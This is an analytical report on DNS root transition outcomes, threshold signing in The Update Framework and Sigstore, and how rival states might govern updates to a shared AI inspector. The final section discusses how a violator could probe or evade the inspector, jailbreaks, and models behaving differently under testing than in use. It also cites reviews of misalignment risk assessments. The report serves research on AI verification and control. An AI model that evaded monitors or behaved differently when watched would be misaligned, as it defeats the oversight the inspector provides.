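The first periodic review of PTI under the new system, which ended in 2021, found that PTI was meeting its contract and recommended only minor changes. Nobody has proposed taking the work away from PTI through the separation procedure. The Empowered Community has never removed the Board or rejected a budget. In 2026 it approved less frequent reviews, which suggests that ICANN's main groups were fairly content, or at least had other priorities.

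Governments did take the voting seat that Rosenzweig had warned about. Strickling had said the United States wanted them to remain purely advisory, so this was a small defeat for it. The seat has not given them control, and the change to the reviews passed in 2026 without their committee's approval.

Calls for intergovernmental control also continued. In June 2021 Russia and China issued a joint statement supporting a larger role for the ITU in internet governance. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly completed a twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, where American control of the root had been a major dispute. The agreed text again supported a shared role for governments, companies, engineers and civil society. It made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual discussion with no authority over the root, a permanent part of the United Nations, but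 did not transfer the IANA functions to any agency.

In June 2018 NTIA, under a new administration, asked the public whether it should try to undo the transfer, and if so how. This was the clearest sign that the US government was reconsidering, but NTIA took no further action. In late 2026 changes to the root zone still went from PTI to Verisign without a government's approval. GAO had pointed out in 2016 that Congress could pass a law if it wanted direct oversight. Congress still could, since ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all under its jurisdiction.

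### Which predictions came true

| Prediction in 2016 | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian governments would gain power over ICANN | Governments gained a vote they cannot win with alone | Mostly wrong so far |
| ICANN would censor the internet without the First Amendment | It refused to remove Russia's domains | Wrong so far; the root is also a poor tool for censoring single sites |
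| ICANN might take over or shut down .gov and .mil | The United States still controls both | Wrong so far |
| ICANN might leave California | It has stayed | Wrong so far |
| The government would lose useful leverage | ICANN removed the .org price limits, and a state official had to intervene in the sale | Partly supported |
| The transfer would weaken demands for UN control | The demands continued and failed | Plausible, but nobody can know what would have happened without it |
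| A delay would lead to a rival root | There was no delay | Never tested |
| The community would be able to restrain a bad Board | It has not used its strongest powers | Never tested |

Fears that ICANN would want to shut down .gov or move to Switzerland were the most clearly wrong, since either step would have damaged ICANN more than anyone else. The more modest worry about leverage has held up better. But Szóka's remedy might not have helped with .org, because NTIA under Strickling insisted that it had no role in such contracts.

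Rosenzweig and DelBianco were both right about the trial period. Rosenzweig said the Empowered Community's main powers were untested, and after ten years they still are. DelBianco predicted this when he argued that a trial of two months or two years would be useless.

ICANN's good behaviour since 2016 seems to owe more to restraint than to its new structure. Nobody forced Marby to refuse Ukraine's request, and no formal safeguard would have acted in time if he had agreed. The restraint was partly self-interested, since ICANN would lose its position if enough countries abandoned its root. That risk gives it good reason to avoid dramatic abuses against large countries, but less reason to be careful with a small country that could not build an alternative, or in a dispute that most of the world would not notice.

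The hardest case, a US government order for ICANN to remove a rival's domain, has not come up. Such an order would reach ICANN, PTI and Verisign together, and refusing it would break the law in the country where all three operate. ICANN could challenge the order in court and would probably have many allies, as it did in the Iranian case. If it lost, only the root server operators and the networks that choose which root to follow could still resist, and some of those are also in the United States.

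## Threshold signatures on software updates: The Update Framework and Sigstore

At the DNS root, only the HSM checks that enough crypto officers have presented their cards, and resolvers receive a single signature. Some software distribution systems have the user's computer check the threshold instead. Each keyholder signs with a separate key, and the computer rejects an update that too few of them have signed.

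The Update Framework (TUF) is an open-source design that works this way. It grew out of an updater for Tor, the anonymity software. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) made the case for it with two break-ins from August 2008. An attacker broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent out a replacement key but vouched for it with the old key, which the attacker might have had. Around the same time, an attacker got a system at Red Hat, a Linux company, to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed that special hardware had stopped the attacker from copying the key. But the signatures on the malicious versions were genuine, and Red Hat had no secure way to make customers' computers stop trusting them.

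### Four roles with separate keys

TUF has four roles, each with its own signed file, keys, threshold and expiry date:

| Role | What its file contains | How keyholders should guard the keys | Suggested lifetime of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and threshold for every role | Several keys, offline | Long, sometimes years |
| Targets | The size and hash of each update | Several keys, offline | About the usual gap between releases |
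| Snapshot | The version number of every current targets file | One key is usually enough | Slightly longer than the gap between changes to the targets files |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | One key, online | As little as a day or two |

When a computer checks for updates, it first looks for a newer root file. It then fetches the timestamp file, the snapshot file that the timestamp file identifies, the targets file and finally the update. It checks the signatures, version number and expiry date of each file before the update, and checks the update against the hash in the targets file.

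A machine has to re-sign the timestamp file constantly, so its key stays online, where a thief is most likely to reach it. TUF therefore gives that key very little power. The next table assumes that a thief has enough of a role's keys to meet its threshold and can also intercept the victim's downloads:

| Roles the thief controls | Install malicious software? | Hide new updates? | Mix files from different releases? |
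|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another role's file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A signature threshold helps only if people keep the keys apart. Samuel and colleagues warn that a small organisation with too many keys will probably store them together, which makes them about as safe as a single key.

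The targets keyholders can also delegate some files to other people. In a trial with PyPI, the main public collection of Python libraries, the designers created a separate role for each of more than 8,000 libraries. A developer could sign updates only to their own library. The role that delegates a file can still approve it alone, so delegation does not create a veto. In the trial, PyPI kept all the top-level keys, so the developers still had to trust PyPI.

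### Replayed and withheld updates

An old version of a program still has a valid signature after its makers fix a security hole, so an attacker can try to reinstall that version. TUF blocks this "rollback attack" with version numbers. A computer that has accepted version 8 of the snapshot file rejects version 7, even if its signatures are valid.

An attacker can also keep replaying last week's files to hide a new update. Expiry dates expose this "freeze attack", which version numbers can't reveal because the files match what the computer already has. If a timestamp file is valid for two weeks, an attacker without any keys can hide an update for at most two weeks before the computer detects a problem. The 21-day signatures at the DNS root limit replay in the same way.

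TUF cannot guarantee that an update arrives, because anyone who controls a connection can cut it. Mathewson (2009) accepted this when announcing TUF's predecessor and promised only that users would be able to detect the interruption. TUF leaves the response to the program that uses it. If that program hides the warning or its user ignores it, the attack succeeds. An attacker who can set the computer's clock back can also make expired files look current.

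A thief with the online keys could exploit version numbers by publishing a snapshot file with an enormous one, which would make computers reject every later genuine file as too old. To recover, the root keyholders replace the stolen keys. Computers that receive the new keys delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files, so they no longer compare new files with the inflated version number.

### Changing the keyholders

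Suppose version 1 of a root file lists keyholders A, B and C and requires two signatures. The group wants version 2 to drop A, add D, E and F, and require three signatures. Under The Update Framework's specification, version 2 needs two signatures from the old list and three from the new one. A signature from someone on both lists counts towards both totals.

| Who signs version 2 | Old list (two needed) | New list (three needed) | Result |
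|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | None | D, E, F | Rejected |
| A, B, D | A, B | B, D | Rejected |
| B, C, D | B, C | B, C, D | Accepted |
| A, B, D, E | A, B | B, D, E | Accepted |

The old threshold stops newcomers from appointing themselves. The new threshold shows that enough of the new group have working keys to make the next change. It doesn't protect against a dishonest old group, because A and B together meet the old threshold. They could invent all the new members and generate their keys, expel C, or reduce the threshold to one.

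A computer that has missed several root file updates fetches every intermediate version and checks them in order, even if some have expired. A laptop that has been off for five years can therefore catch up by itself, unlike the router that missed the DNS root's new key. Until it catches up, however, it trusts the old keys, so a thief with enough retired keys could give it a forged next root file. TUF has no equivalent of the 30-day wait in RFC 5011. If a thief obtains a full threshold of root keys, users need a new root file from another source, and the specification describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible" because the thief may already have taken over their machines.

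### Sigstore's five keyholders

Sigstore is a free service that lets open-source developers sign software without guarding a key for years. A developer logs in with an account from a company such as GitHub or Google, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the program and discards the key. TUF files controlled by five people specify which certificates users' computers should accept. Those five people vouch for Sigstore's certificate authority and public log, but they don't approve the developers' programs, just as the crypto officers don't approve entries for .fr.

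Sigstore's first five keyholders created their keys on hardware tokens during a live-streamed ceremony in June 2021. Sigstore counted more than 80 viewers, dozens of whom verified each step. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway worked at Red Hat, Dan Lorenc at Google, Marina Moore at New York University and Santiago Torres-Arias at Purdue University. Any change to the root needs signatures from three of the five, so no employer could make one alone.

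The keys belong to individuals who can change jobs, though, so a company could gain a second or third keyholder by hiring one. Callaway had moved to Google by 2024, according to Sigstore, and Lorenc became chief executive of the security company Chainguard.

Sigstore originally planned to rotate its keyholders after about a year and a half on average. The project's record of its keys, *root-signing*, shows one replacement, when Joshua Lock took over from Hinds in July 2022. In January 2023 the project was still considering term limits. Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust*, from 2026, still describes five keyholders responsible for all policy changes.

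Sigstore's keyholders no longer need a joint ceremony. Two or three times a year, the project posts a proposed change on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Each keyholder reviews it, signs with a YubiKey (a small hardware token) at their own computer and submits the signature publicly. Sigstore asks keyholders to carry the token on long trips, or warn the others, in case of an emergency. Sigstore can work this way because, unlike PTI, it doesn't keep its keys behind shared physical barriers.

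The keyholders also have a stronger veto than the crypto officers. If three refuse, nobody can drill a box and sign without them, but if three lose their tokens, nobody can sign a new root file either. On ICANN's assumption that 5% of people are dishonest, the chance of at least three dishonest keyholders among five is about 1 in 860. That is lower than the 1 in 266 for three crypto officers among seven, but conspirators at the DNS root also have to recruit staff and get past the safes.

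Sigstore's arrangement weakens TUF's safeguards in two ways. The same five people hold the root and targets keys, which leaves fewer keys to guard but lets one group of colluding keyholders take over both roles. All five also use YubiKeys, although Samuel and colleagues recommend generating keys with different software in case one product has a flaw.

Software has caused more visible trouble than the keyholders have. Around March 2024, Sigstore adopted a new root file that some older programs could not read, and it told their users to upgrade. *Rewriting Root Signing* (Kukkonen 2024) describes how the project rebuilt its signing process with new tools. Sigstore was more cautious when it introduced a new public log in October 2025. Its *Rekor v2 GA* explains that it first sent users the key for checking the new log, and would wait for them to upgrade before directing signers there. For the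 same reason, PTI had published KSK-2024 long before using it.

The threshold also limited the damage from a January 2026 bug in an old Sigstore program that did not properly restrict where it saved downloaded files. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24137*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, users of the public service were safe because a quorum of keyholders validated the files.

### Public logs

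Suppose a court orders three keyholders at a software company to sign a special version of a program for one customer. The customer's computer accepts it, everyone else gets the ordinary version, and nobody notices. Conspirators with the DNS root's master key could similarly send forged records to one country's resolvers.

A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signatures. If users' computers reject any program that is missing from the log, the company has to publish evidence of the special version before the customer's computer will accept it. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records each program's hash, signature and certificate, but not the program itself. An outsider would see an unexplained entry but would need the file to find out what the program did.

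Rekor uses a Merkle tree to make changes to old entries detectable. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results, and so on until one hash represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To prove that a program is among a million entries, the operator needs only about 20 hashes.

The operator could still show one log to the victim and another to everyone else. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposed that computers accept an authority's statement only if many independent witnesses have also signed it. An attacker with the authority's keys would then have to show the forgery to the witnesses, who would probably expose it. Sigstore planned to build witnessing into its new log but listed the feature as unfinished when it released a test version in April 2025.

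Somebody also has to read the log. Developers can use a program from Sigstore to watch for signatures made in their name. But Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that misbehaviour by its own services might go undetected if no outsider monitors them. Funk (2025), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, quotes the software developer Simon Josefsson, who thinks signatures without transparency are ineffective against practical attacks. Josefsson also criticises Sigstore's complexity, which matters because outsiders have to understand a system to monitor it well.

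### Reproducible builds

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that computers run. Someone who tampers with the machine running the compiler can put a back door into that file without changing the source. Reviewers of the source would not find the back door, and keyholders could sign the file in good faith.

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Outsiders can then compile the program and compare its hash with the one in the log. Small details, such as the time of compilation, can make the hashes differ. Debian, another Linux distribution, fixed the reproducibility of its package for sigstore-go, one of Sigstore's own tools, in December 2025.

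*CHAINIAC*, by Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, proposed an update system that combines these methods. According to *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017), CHAINIAC's witnesses accept a release only if enough developers have signed it. Other machines compile the source and check that it produces the published program. This protects users who would never rebuild a program themselves, provided that the people running those machines are independent of the developers. The check can't reveal a back door in a compiler that the developers and those machines all use.

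### Approved software can still be harmful

The Update Framework (TUF) does not examine the contents of the files it delivers, which its specification calls "opaque". Samuel and colleagues assume that a project manages its code securely and leave that process outside their design. If a developer hides a back door in the source, reviewers miss it and enough keyholders sign, the signatures will be valid, the log will be accurate, and anyone who rebuilds the program will get the same back door.

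A valid signature can also come from the wrong repository. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that TUF cannot establish which repository is authoritative for a given package name. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the name of a company's private one, and a misconfigured computer may fetch the public version. TUF would correctly verify it as a package from the public repository.

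The keyholders' judgement is another possible safeguard, and Sigstore asks them to check that changes are "sensible" before signing. This is feasible because the files contain only a few certificates and public keys. A large program may take months to review, and a signature doesn't show how long the signer spent on it. The same applies to AI models, which developers have been able to sign with a dedicated Sigstore tool since April 2025. In a May 2025 post for users, Sigstore acknowledged that there is no quick, definitive way to tell whether downloaded software is safe, even when it is signed.

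## Could shared custody govern updates to a common AI inspector?

Nobody has yet built an AI inspector for rival parties to share. Researchers have proposed machines that could do parts of the job, and a few have worked out how rival states might approve changes to such a machine. The four parts of an update, the voting rules and the comparison of remedies below are inferences from the DNS root and The Update Framework (TUF).

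### Machines that rivals might trust

A neutral organisation could visit each country's data centres and share only its overall findings. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says it would be extremely difficult to find one that every major power would trust, and proposes using hardware instead. A secure processor beside each AI chip, protected against tampering, would check or restrict the chip's work.

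The rules in those processors would need updates. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines a simple procedure:

1. The manufacturer builds the approvers' public keys into each processor. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.
2. Every approver must sign a change to the rules.
3. Each update has a limited life, such as three months, after which users are expected to install a newer one.
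4. If the approvers can't agree on a new update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

One state can therefore stop a change, but it can't hold the others hostage by letting the current rules run out.

A companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), allows for any threshold of approvers. It points out that an update can change how a processor accepts later updates, so a state that signs one careless change could lose its say over all later ones. Originally, each set of rules was meant to limit what later sets could contain, which would have reduced this danger, but the 2025 papers treat that as probably infeasible at first.

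These procedures govern rules for chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes something closer to an AI inspector, an "Evaluations Bot" that rival countries would build together and use to test one another's models. The bot would have direct access to the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, but would release only a result that gave away no secrets. Scher and Thiergart thought this kind of work might be feasible in one to four years, but warned that a model capable enough for the task might not be trustworthy. The bot would also have to resist jailbreaks, inputs that cause a model to ignore its rules. Their description does not include a procedure for changing the bot.

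Other proposals also focus on getting a trusted system to work in the first place. The LessWrong post *defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggests that secure AI systems could act as intermediaries for information too sensitive to share directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with 18 experts, works out how a country could show that its models, data and code comply with an agreement. It takes the compliance tests as given, so it leaves open who may revise them.

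### The four parts of an update

An update to an AI inspector could change its weights, its list of violations, its reporting thresholds or the software around it. The list defines what counts as a violation, such as a training run above an agreed size. The thresholds set how strong the evidence must be before the inspector reports a violation. The software feeds evidence to the model, controls what leaves the site and checks the signatures on the next update.

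Different people are competent to judge each part. One possible division of the four powers is:

| Part | Proposes | Approves | Signs | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The joint team that trains the inspector | Each party's technical reviewers, after tests | Keyholders named by each party | The inspector's hardware at each site |
| List of violations | Any party to the agreement | Governments, as for an amendment to the agreement | The same keyholders, on their governments' instructions | The same hardware, after notice to the site's owner |
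| Reporting thresholds | The joint team, with estimates of error rates | Governments, on their reviewers' advice | The same keyholders, on their governments' instructions | The same hardware, after notice to the site's owner |
| Surrounding software | The joint team, or anyone who finds a bug | Each party's reviewers, after rebuilding the program | Keyholders named by each party | The inspector's hardware at each site |

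Rivals could not leave approval to one organisation, as is done with PTI for the DNS root. Each party would have to approve updates itself and instruct its own keyholders. The keyholders should also sign with separate keys, as in TUF, and the inspector's hardware should count the signatures. There would then be no central custodian whose staff could drill open a box and use an absent party's credentials.

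Getting updates accepted would be harder than at the DNS root, where most resolver operators want the correct key. The inspector's hardware would sit in a building owned by the party under inspection, which would prefer a worse inspector if it had something to hide. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly notes that chip operators can decline an update if installing it is voluntary.

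The parties could discuss the four parts separately, but they would have to sign them together. A reporting threshold that works well with one version of the model may be far too strict with the next. If each part had its own signature, someone could combine new weights with last year's threshold, and every signature would still be valid. TUF prevents this with its snapshot file. The inspector could use a similar file containing the hashes of all four parts, and its hardware would reject any other combination.

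Even a one-line change can be contentious. Suppose the inspector gives each record a suspicion score and reports anything above 90. One lawful record in 1,000 scores above 90, and one in 10,000 scores above 95. For a party with a million lawful records a month, raising the threshold to 95 would cut false reports from 1,000 a month to 100. But if 80% of real violations score above 90 and only 50% score above 95, the inspector would also miss 30 more of every 100 violations. Engineers might reasonably call the change a bug fix because it reduces false reports, while a suspicious government might call it a concession to cheats because it lets more violations through.

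### What a keyholder could check

Participants at a root key ceremony check a short request, and Verisign's keys and the published schedule allow only one correct version of it.

A keyholder could read the inspector's list of violations and its reporting thresholds, and could ask lawyers and engineers what they mean. The weights would be harder to review, because a large model has billions of them and many different sets would produce an acceptable inspector. A matching hash would show that the keyholder had received the same file as everyone else, but not whether the file was any good.

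Arms inspectors have had an easier time because they could measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, and experts from both sides could check the measurements. The paper argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they occur.

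#### Repeating the training

If the weights are unreadable, the parties can at least check where they came from. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that runs a training job and produces a signed record of it. A verifier can check the signature and compare the hashes of the model and dataset with those in the record. This would reveal whether someone had replaced the finished weights.

The verifier could also repeat some of the training. During a long run, engineers save copies of the model called checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a method in which a verifier picks some of these, reruns the training from each one to the next, and checks whether the result matches the saved copy. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 50 at random. If someone tampered with a single stretch, the verifier has a 5% chance of finding it.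 If someone tampered with 50, the chance of finding at least one is about 93%.

Because the parties to a common inspector would own it jointly, they could do better by repeating the whole training run. An update that starts from the previous version's weights might also need much less computing than training the original model did. Chips can round numbers in slightly different ways, so the engineers would have to fix the order of calculations or agree how large a difference to tolerate.

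Repeating the training would show that the declared data and code produce the weights, roughly as a reproducible build does for an ordinary program. But if the data contained misleading examples, every party would reproduce the same bad model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also allows for a dishonest party that submits misleading code. Reviewers would have to examine both the data and the code, and the data could be too large for anyone to read.

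Some of the data would also be secret. The best examples of concealment might come from one government's spies, who would not want to tell a rival what they had noticed. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak it, but they call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

#### Testing it together

Each party could prepare its own tests, consisting of simulated violations and lawful activity that might look suspicious. Before seeing the new version, it would give the others a hash of its tests so it couldn't change them later to suit the result. The parties would then run the old and new versions on every test in a sealed room and release only the scores.

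This would catch many honest mistakes. If the new version found all of 300 randomly chosen violations, the parties could be 95% confident that it missed fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. But this confidence would not extend to other kinds, and a violator would look for a method that the tests had left out rather than choose one at random.

Repeated inspections help less against such a violator than they appear to. Scher and Thiergart discuss a filter that one country would use to check what another asks its AI models. They note that the filter could miss most violating queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many. A filter that catches only one violating query in twenty has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one in a hundred. But this assumes that its misses are independent, an assumption that also makes ICANN's collusion estimate look reassuring.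 If the filter has a blind spot for the violator's method, it may miss all hundred.

Joint testing also conflicts with the need to keep violators from learning how the inspector works. A party with its own copy of the weights could test ways of hiding a training run until one got past the inspector. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart want the filter's workings hidden from the country it monitors. That makes sense when one country supplies the filter and another has to run it. With a common inspector, however, the parties reviewing an update are also the ones being monitored, so the weights can't be hidden from them without preventing them from examining the weights as reviewers. A compromise would be to allow a limited number of tests in a sealed room, although reviewers would learn less about the inspector than they wanted and a potential cheat would probably still learn more than the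 other parties liked.

There is also no agreed standard for passing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on the tests. A model may also behave differently in use than it did in testing. The AI company Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026).

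METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of that assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR thought Anthropic was probably right that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend), but based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

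Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so reviewers with full access to a jointly built inspector might learn more. They would also be judging whether the inspector finds breaches, which is a narrower question than whether a general-purpose model could cause a catastrophe. But they would face people trying to fool them, and a mistake could help a military rival. If limited capabilities are the best reason to trust a model, the parties should choose the least capable model that can do the job, and be suspicious of an update that makes it much more capable than the job requires.

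Reviewers may also be unable to explain their decisions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that it had relied on evidence it couldn't publish. A government that refused an update might have an equally good reason to keep its evidence secret, and its rivals would then see only the refusal.

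#### Proving things about the software

The software surrounding the model's weights offers the best prospect of real assurance. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years. A small program can check every step, so a government could accept a proof from a rival, or from a rival's AI, without trusting whoever wrote it, an advantage that no test of the weights has.

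According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 specified entry points into the libraries and show that the programs exit normally, without crashing or misusing memory, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs rely on a model of the processor and operating system, so a hardware fault could still cause trouble.

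An inspector would need proofs of different properties, perhaps that its hardware rejects an update with too few signatures, or that its software never sends out more than an agreed report. These proofs look like reasonable next steps because engineers can state both properties precisely. People would still have to read each statement and decide whether it captured what they wanted. For example, software proven to send only reports of the right length and format could still send one that accuses the wrong party.

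Proofs about the model's judgement are much further off, because nobody has a precise mathematical definition of a concealed data centre to use in them. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that "provably safe AI", which includes formal proofs about AI agents, was three to fifteen years away. AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, but they would still need that definition.

### Counting keys by bloc

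An inspector's keyholders would probably follow their governments' instructions, so it makes more sense to count blocs than individuals. Suppose bloc A holds three of seven keys, and blocs B and C hold two each. A bloc can sign an update alone if it has at least as many keys as the threshold, and can block one alone if the other blocs together have fewer keys than the threshold.

| Signatures needed | Who can pass an update | Who can block one alone | Keys A would need from outside |
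|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A alone, or B and C together | Nobody | 0 |
| 4 | Any two blocs | Nobody | 1 |
| 5 | A with either B or C | A | 2 |
| 6 | All three blocs together | Every bloc | 3 |
| 7 | All three, using every key | Every bloc, and every keyholder | 4 |

The DNS root's three-of-seven rule for activating an HSM would be unsafe here because bloc A, which has three keyholders, could rewrite the inspector by itself. If four signatures were required, any two blocs could overrule the third. If five were required, A would have a veto, while B and C, with two keyholders each, would not. A would have this advantage only because seven keyholders can't be divided equally among three blocs.

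Requiring six signatures protects the smaller blocs less well than they might expect, although it looks like the natural choice for parties who insist on unanimity and still works if one keyholder loses a key. A and B have five keys between them, so they need only one of C's two keyholders to defect. If each keyholder has a 5% chance of being willing, the rate ICANN assumes, the chance that at least one is willing is 9.75%. With seven signatures, A and B would need both, and the chance falls to 0.25%, but a single lost key would stop every update.

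It would be better to give each bloc three keys and have the hardware require two signatures from every bloc. Extra keys would no longer give a bloc more votes, and each bloc could lose one key without stopping updates. A bloc's rivals would need two of its three keyholders to defect, which has about a 0.7% chance at the same 5% rate.

Like ICANN's estimate, these figures depend on keyholders acting independently, but a purge or a coup could compromise all three of a bloc's keys at once.

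### Why two blocs face a starker choice

With three blocs, a threshold of four prevents any bloc from signing alone and also prevents any bloc from blocking alone. Two blocs can't have both protections. The proof is short:

1. Suppose blocs A and B hold all the keys between them, and A can't block an update alone.
2. An update can then pass without any of A's signatures.
3. The only other signatures are B's, so B can sign alone.
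4. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that if B can't block alone, A can sign alone.

So if neither bloc can block alone, each can sign alone. If signing takes m keys, and A holds a keys and B holds b, then neither can block alone only if a and b are both at least m, and neither can sign alone only if both are less than m. No value of m satisfies both conditions. Adding keyholders, weighting votes or requiring a certain mixture of signatures doesn't change this, because the four steps don't depend on how the rule counts.

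When two rivals share custody, either both can veto updates to the inspector, each can update it alone, or one controls it completely. If A holds four keys and B holds three, a threshold of three or less lets either act alone, a threshold of four gives A complete control, and a threshold of five or more gives both a veto. Rivals who want a shared inspector would presumably choose mutual vetoes.

If C allies with A in the earlier example, the three blocs become two, with five keys against B's two. Thresholds of four and five, which had required agreement between rivals, now let the alliance rewrite the inspector without B. Only a threshold of six or seven still protects B. A party that can't be sure the other two will stay rivals therefore has good reason to insist on a veto from the start.

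Adding a neutral keyholder avoids this result only because control is no longer split between two blocs. If two rivals have three keys each, a neutral party has one, and the threshold is four, neither rival can sign or block alone. But the neutral party then decides every dispute, so the rivals have to find someone they both trust with that power. That difficulty led researchers to propose trusted hardware. A coin toss could also break ties, but few governments would let chance decide what their rivals can hide from the inspector.

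### When one party refuses an update

Mutual vetoes let an honest party block a malicious update, but they also let a cheating party block a good one. Suppose three blocs must approve every update unanimously, and the current version of the inspector took effect on 1 January 2027 and expires after 90 days. On 1 February, engineers discover that it fails to recognise a new type of AI chip. They finish and test a repair by 8 February. The dates below assume that reviewers can approve the repair the same day, which is optimistic.

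| Rule | If everyone wants the repair | If a violator refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Each party may keep the old version at its own sites | Every site has the repair on 8 February | The violator's sites keep the flaw indefinitely |
| New versions wait 30 days | Every site has it on 10 March | The violator can still refuse, and has 30 days' warning |
| Versions expire after 90 days unless a majority extends them | Every site has it on 8 February | The old version can stop on 1 April, perhaps leaving no inspector |
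| Any two blocs can approve an emergency repair | Every site has it on 8 February | Every site has it on 8 February, but two blocs can also impose a malicious update on the third |

#### Keeping the old version

If each party had the right to keep the old version at its own sites, an honest party could refuse an update it distrusted without denying it to everyone else. But the parties would be under different standards, and the honest ones would bear a burden that the violator had escaped. They might limit the right to one version, so that a party could skip the February repair but would have to accept the next version or leave the scheme. That would eventually force a decision, but honest doubters would have to choose between an update they feared and no agreement.

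This right would also complicate any defence against rollback attacks, because the inspector's hardware would have to distinguish a party declining an update from one trying to reinstall an older version.

#### Waiting

Resolvers benefit automatically from the 30-day wait in RFC 5011, but a delay would help an inspector's reviewers only if they used the time. During the delay, the new version could run beside the old one, as in the 2016 test of the root zone system. Its reports would stay sealed until the parties compared them with the old version's. A comparison on real sites would reveal false alarms that invented tests had missed. The parties would first have to approve the software that kept the reports sealed.

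The drawback of a long wait is that announcing a repair reveals the flaw before the repair takes effect. A violator that learns the new version recognises a certain chip also learns that the old version doesn't, and it has a month to use those chips or move them. A long wait therefore suits additions to the list of violations, where the parties need time to comply anyway. When a repair covers something the inspector should already have caught, the wait mostly helps violators.

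#### Letting versions expire

Expiry dates work better for chips than they would for an inspector. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how a chip could need a new licence every three months, so its owner could ignore an update for only that long. An owner who wants to keep using valuable chips has a strong reason to install the update. An expired inspector stops inspecting, so a violator would want to let it expire.

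The agreement would therefore have to specify a consequence that the violator liked even less. The site might have to stop the work that the inspector monitored, or admit human inspectors until the parties approved a new version. An honest bloc would face the same penalty if it refused an update for good reasons. Two hostile blocs could exploit this by offering the honest bloc only a malicious version and refusing to extend the current one.

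If a majority can extend the current version, a lone violator can't end the inspector's use. It can only keep the flawed version in place for as long as the other two parties prefer it to the fallback. This obstruction is weaker, but still useful to a party hiding something that the flaw prevents the inspector from detecting.

#### An emergency route

Rivals could not leave emergencies to a custodian's judgement, as the crypto officers did in 2020. They would need to agree beforehand on who could declare one and what it would allow. Two of three blocs might have the power to:

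- return to the last version that everyone had approved;
- suspend reports about a type of violation that the inspector was misidentifying;
- repair the surrounding software, provided that the agreed proofs still passed.

Each measure could expire after 14 days unless all three blocs confirmed it. These powers would allow a quick response to false accusations and leaks, because the first step in either case is usually to make the inspector do less. A bloc that abused them could weaken the inspector for two weeks, possibly long enough to finish hidden work, so the parties should also limit how often anyone could use them.

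None of these powers would repair February's flaw, because the inspector needs new weights to recognise something new. If two blocs could approve new weights in an emergency, they could train the inspector to do almost anything and impose the result on the third. A narrow emergency route is safe because it excludes new weights, but they are also the repair that a violator would be most likely to refuse.

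While the parties argued over the update, they could, for example, count the new chips by hand or put seals on them. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. Manual checks would bring back some of the human inspectors that the AI was meant to replace, but only at the sites in dispute. An honest party that feared the update might admit a few inspectors instead, so a party that refused both would look much more suspicious.

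#### With only two parties

The two-bloc result applies separately to each kind of decision, so two rivals can choose different rules for changing the inspector and for keeping it running. They could require both signatures for a new version but let either rival extend the old version alone. A unilateral extension is fairly safe, because it can only preserve a version that both had already accepted.

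An emergency route can't follow the three-bloc model. If it needs both rivals' signatures, a violator can block it, and if it needs only one, a violator can use it to suspend the inspector whenever something incriminating is about to be discovered. The rivals might allow each side one short suspension a year, or have no emergency route and rely on human visits.

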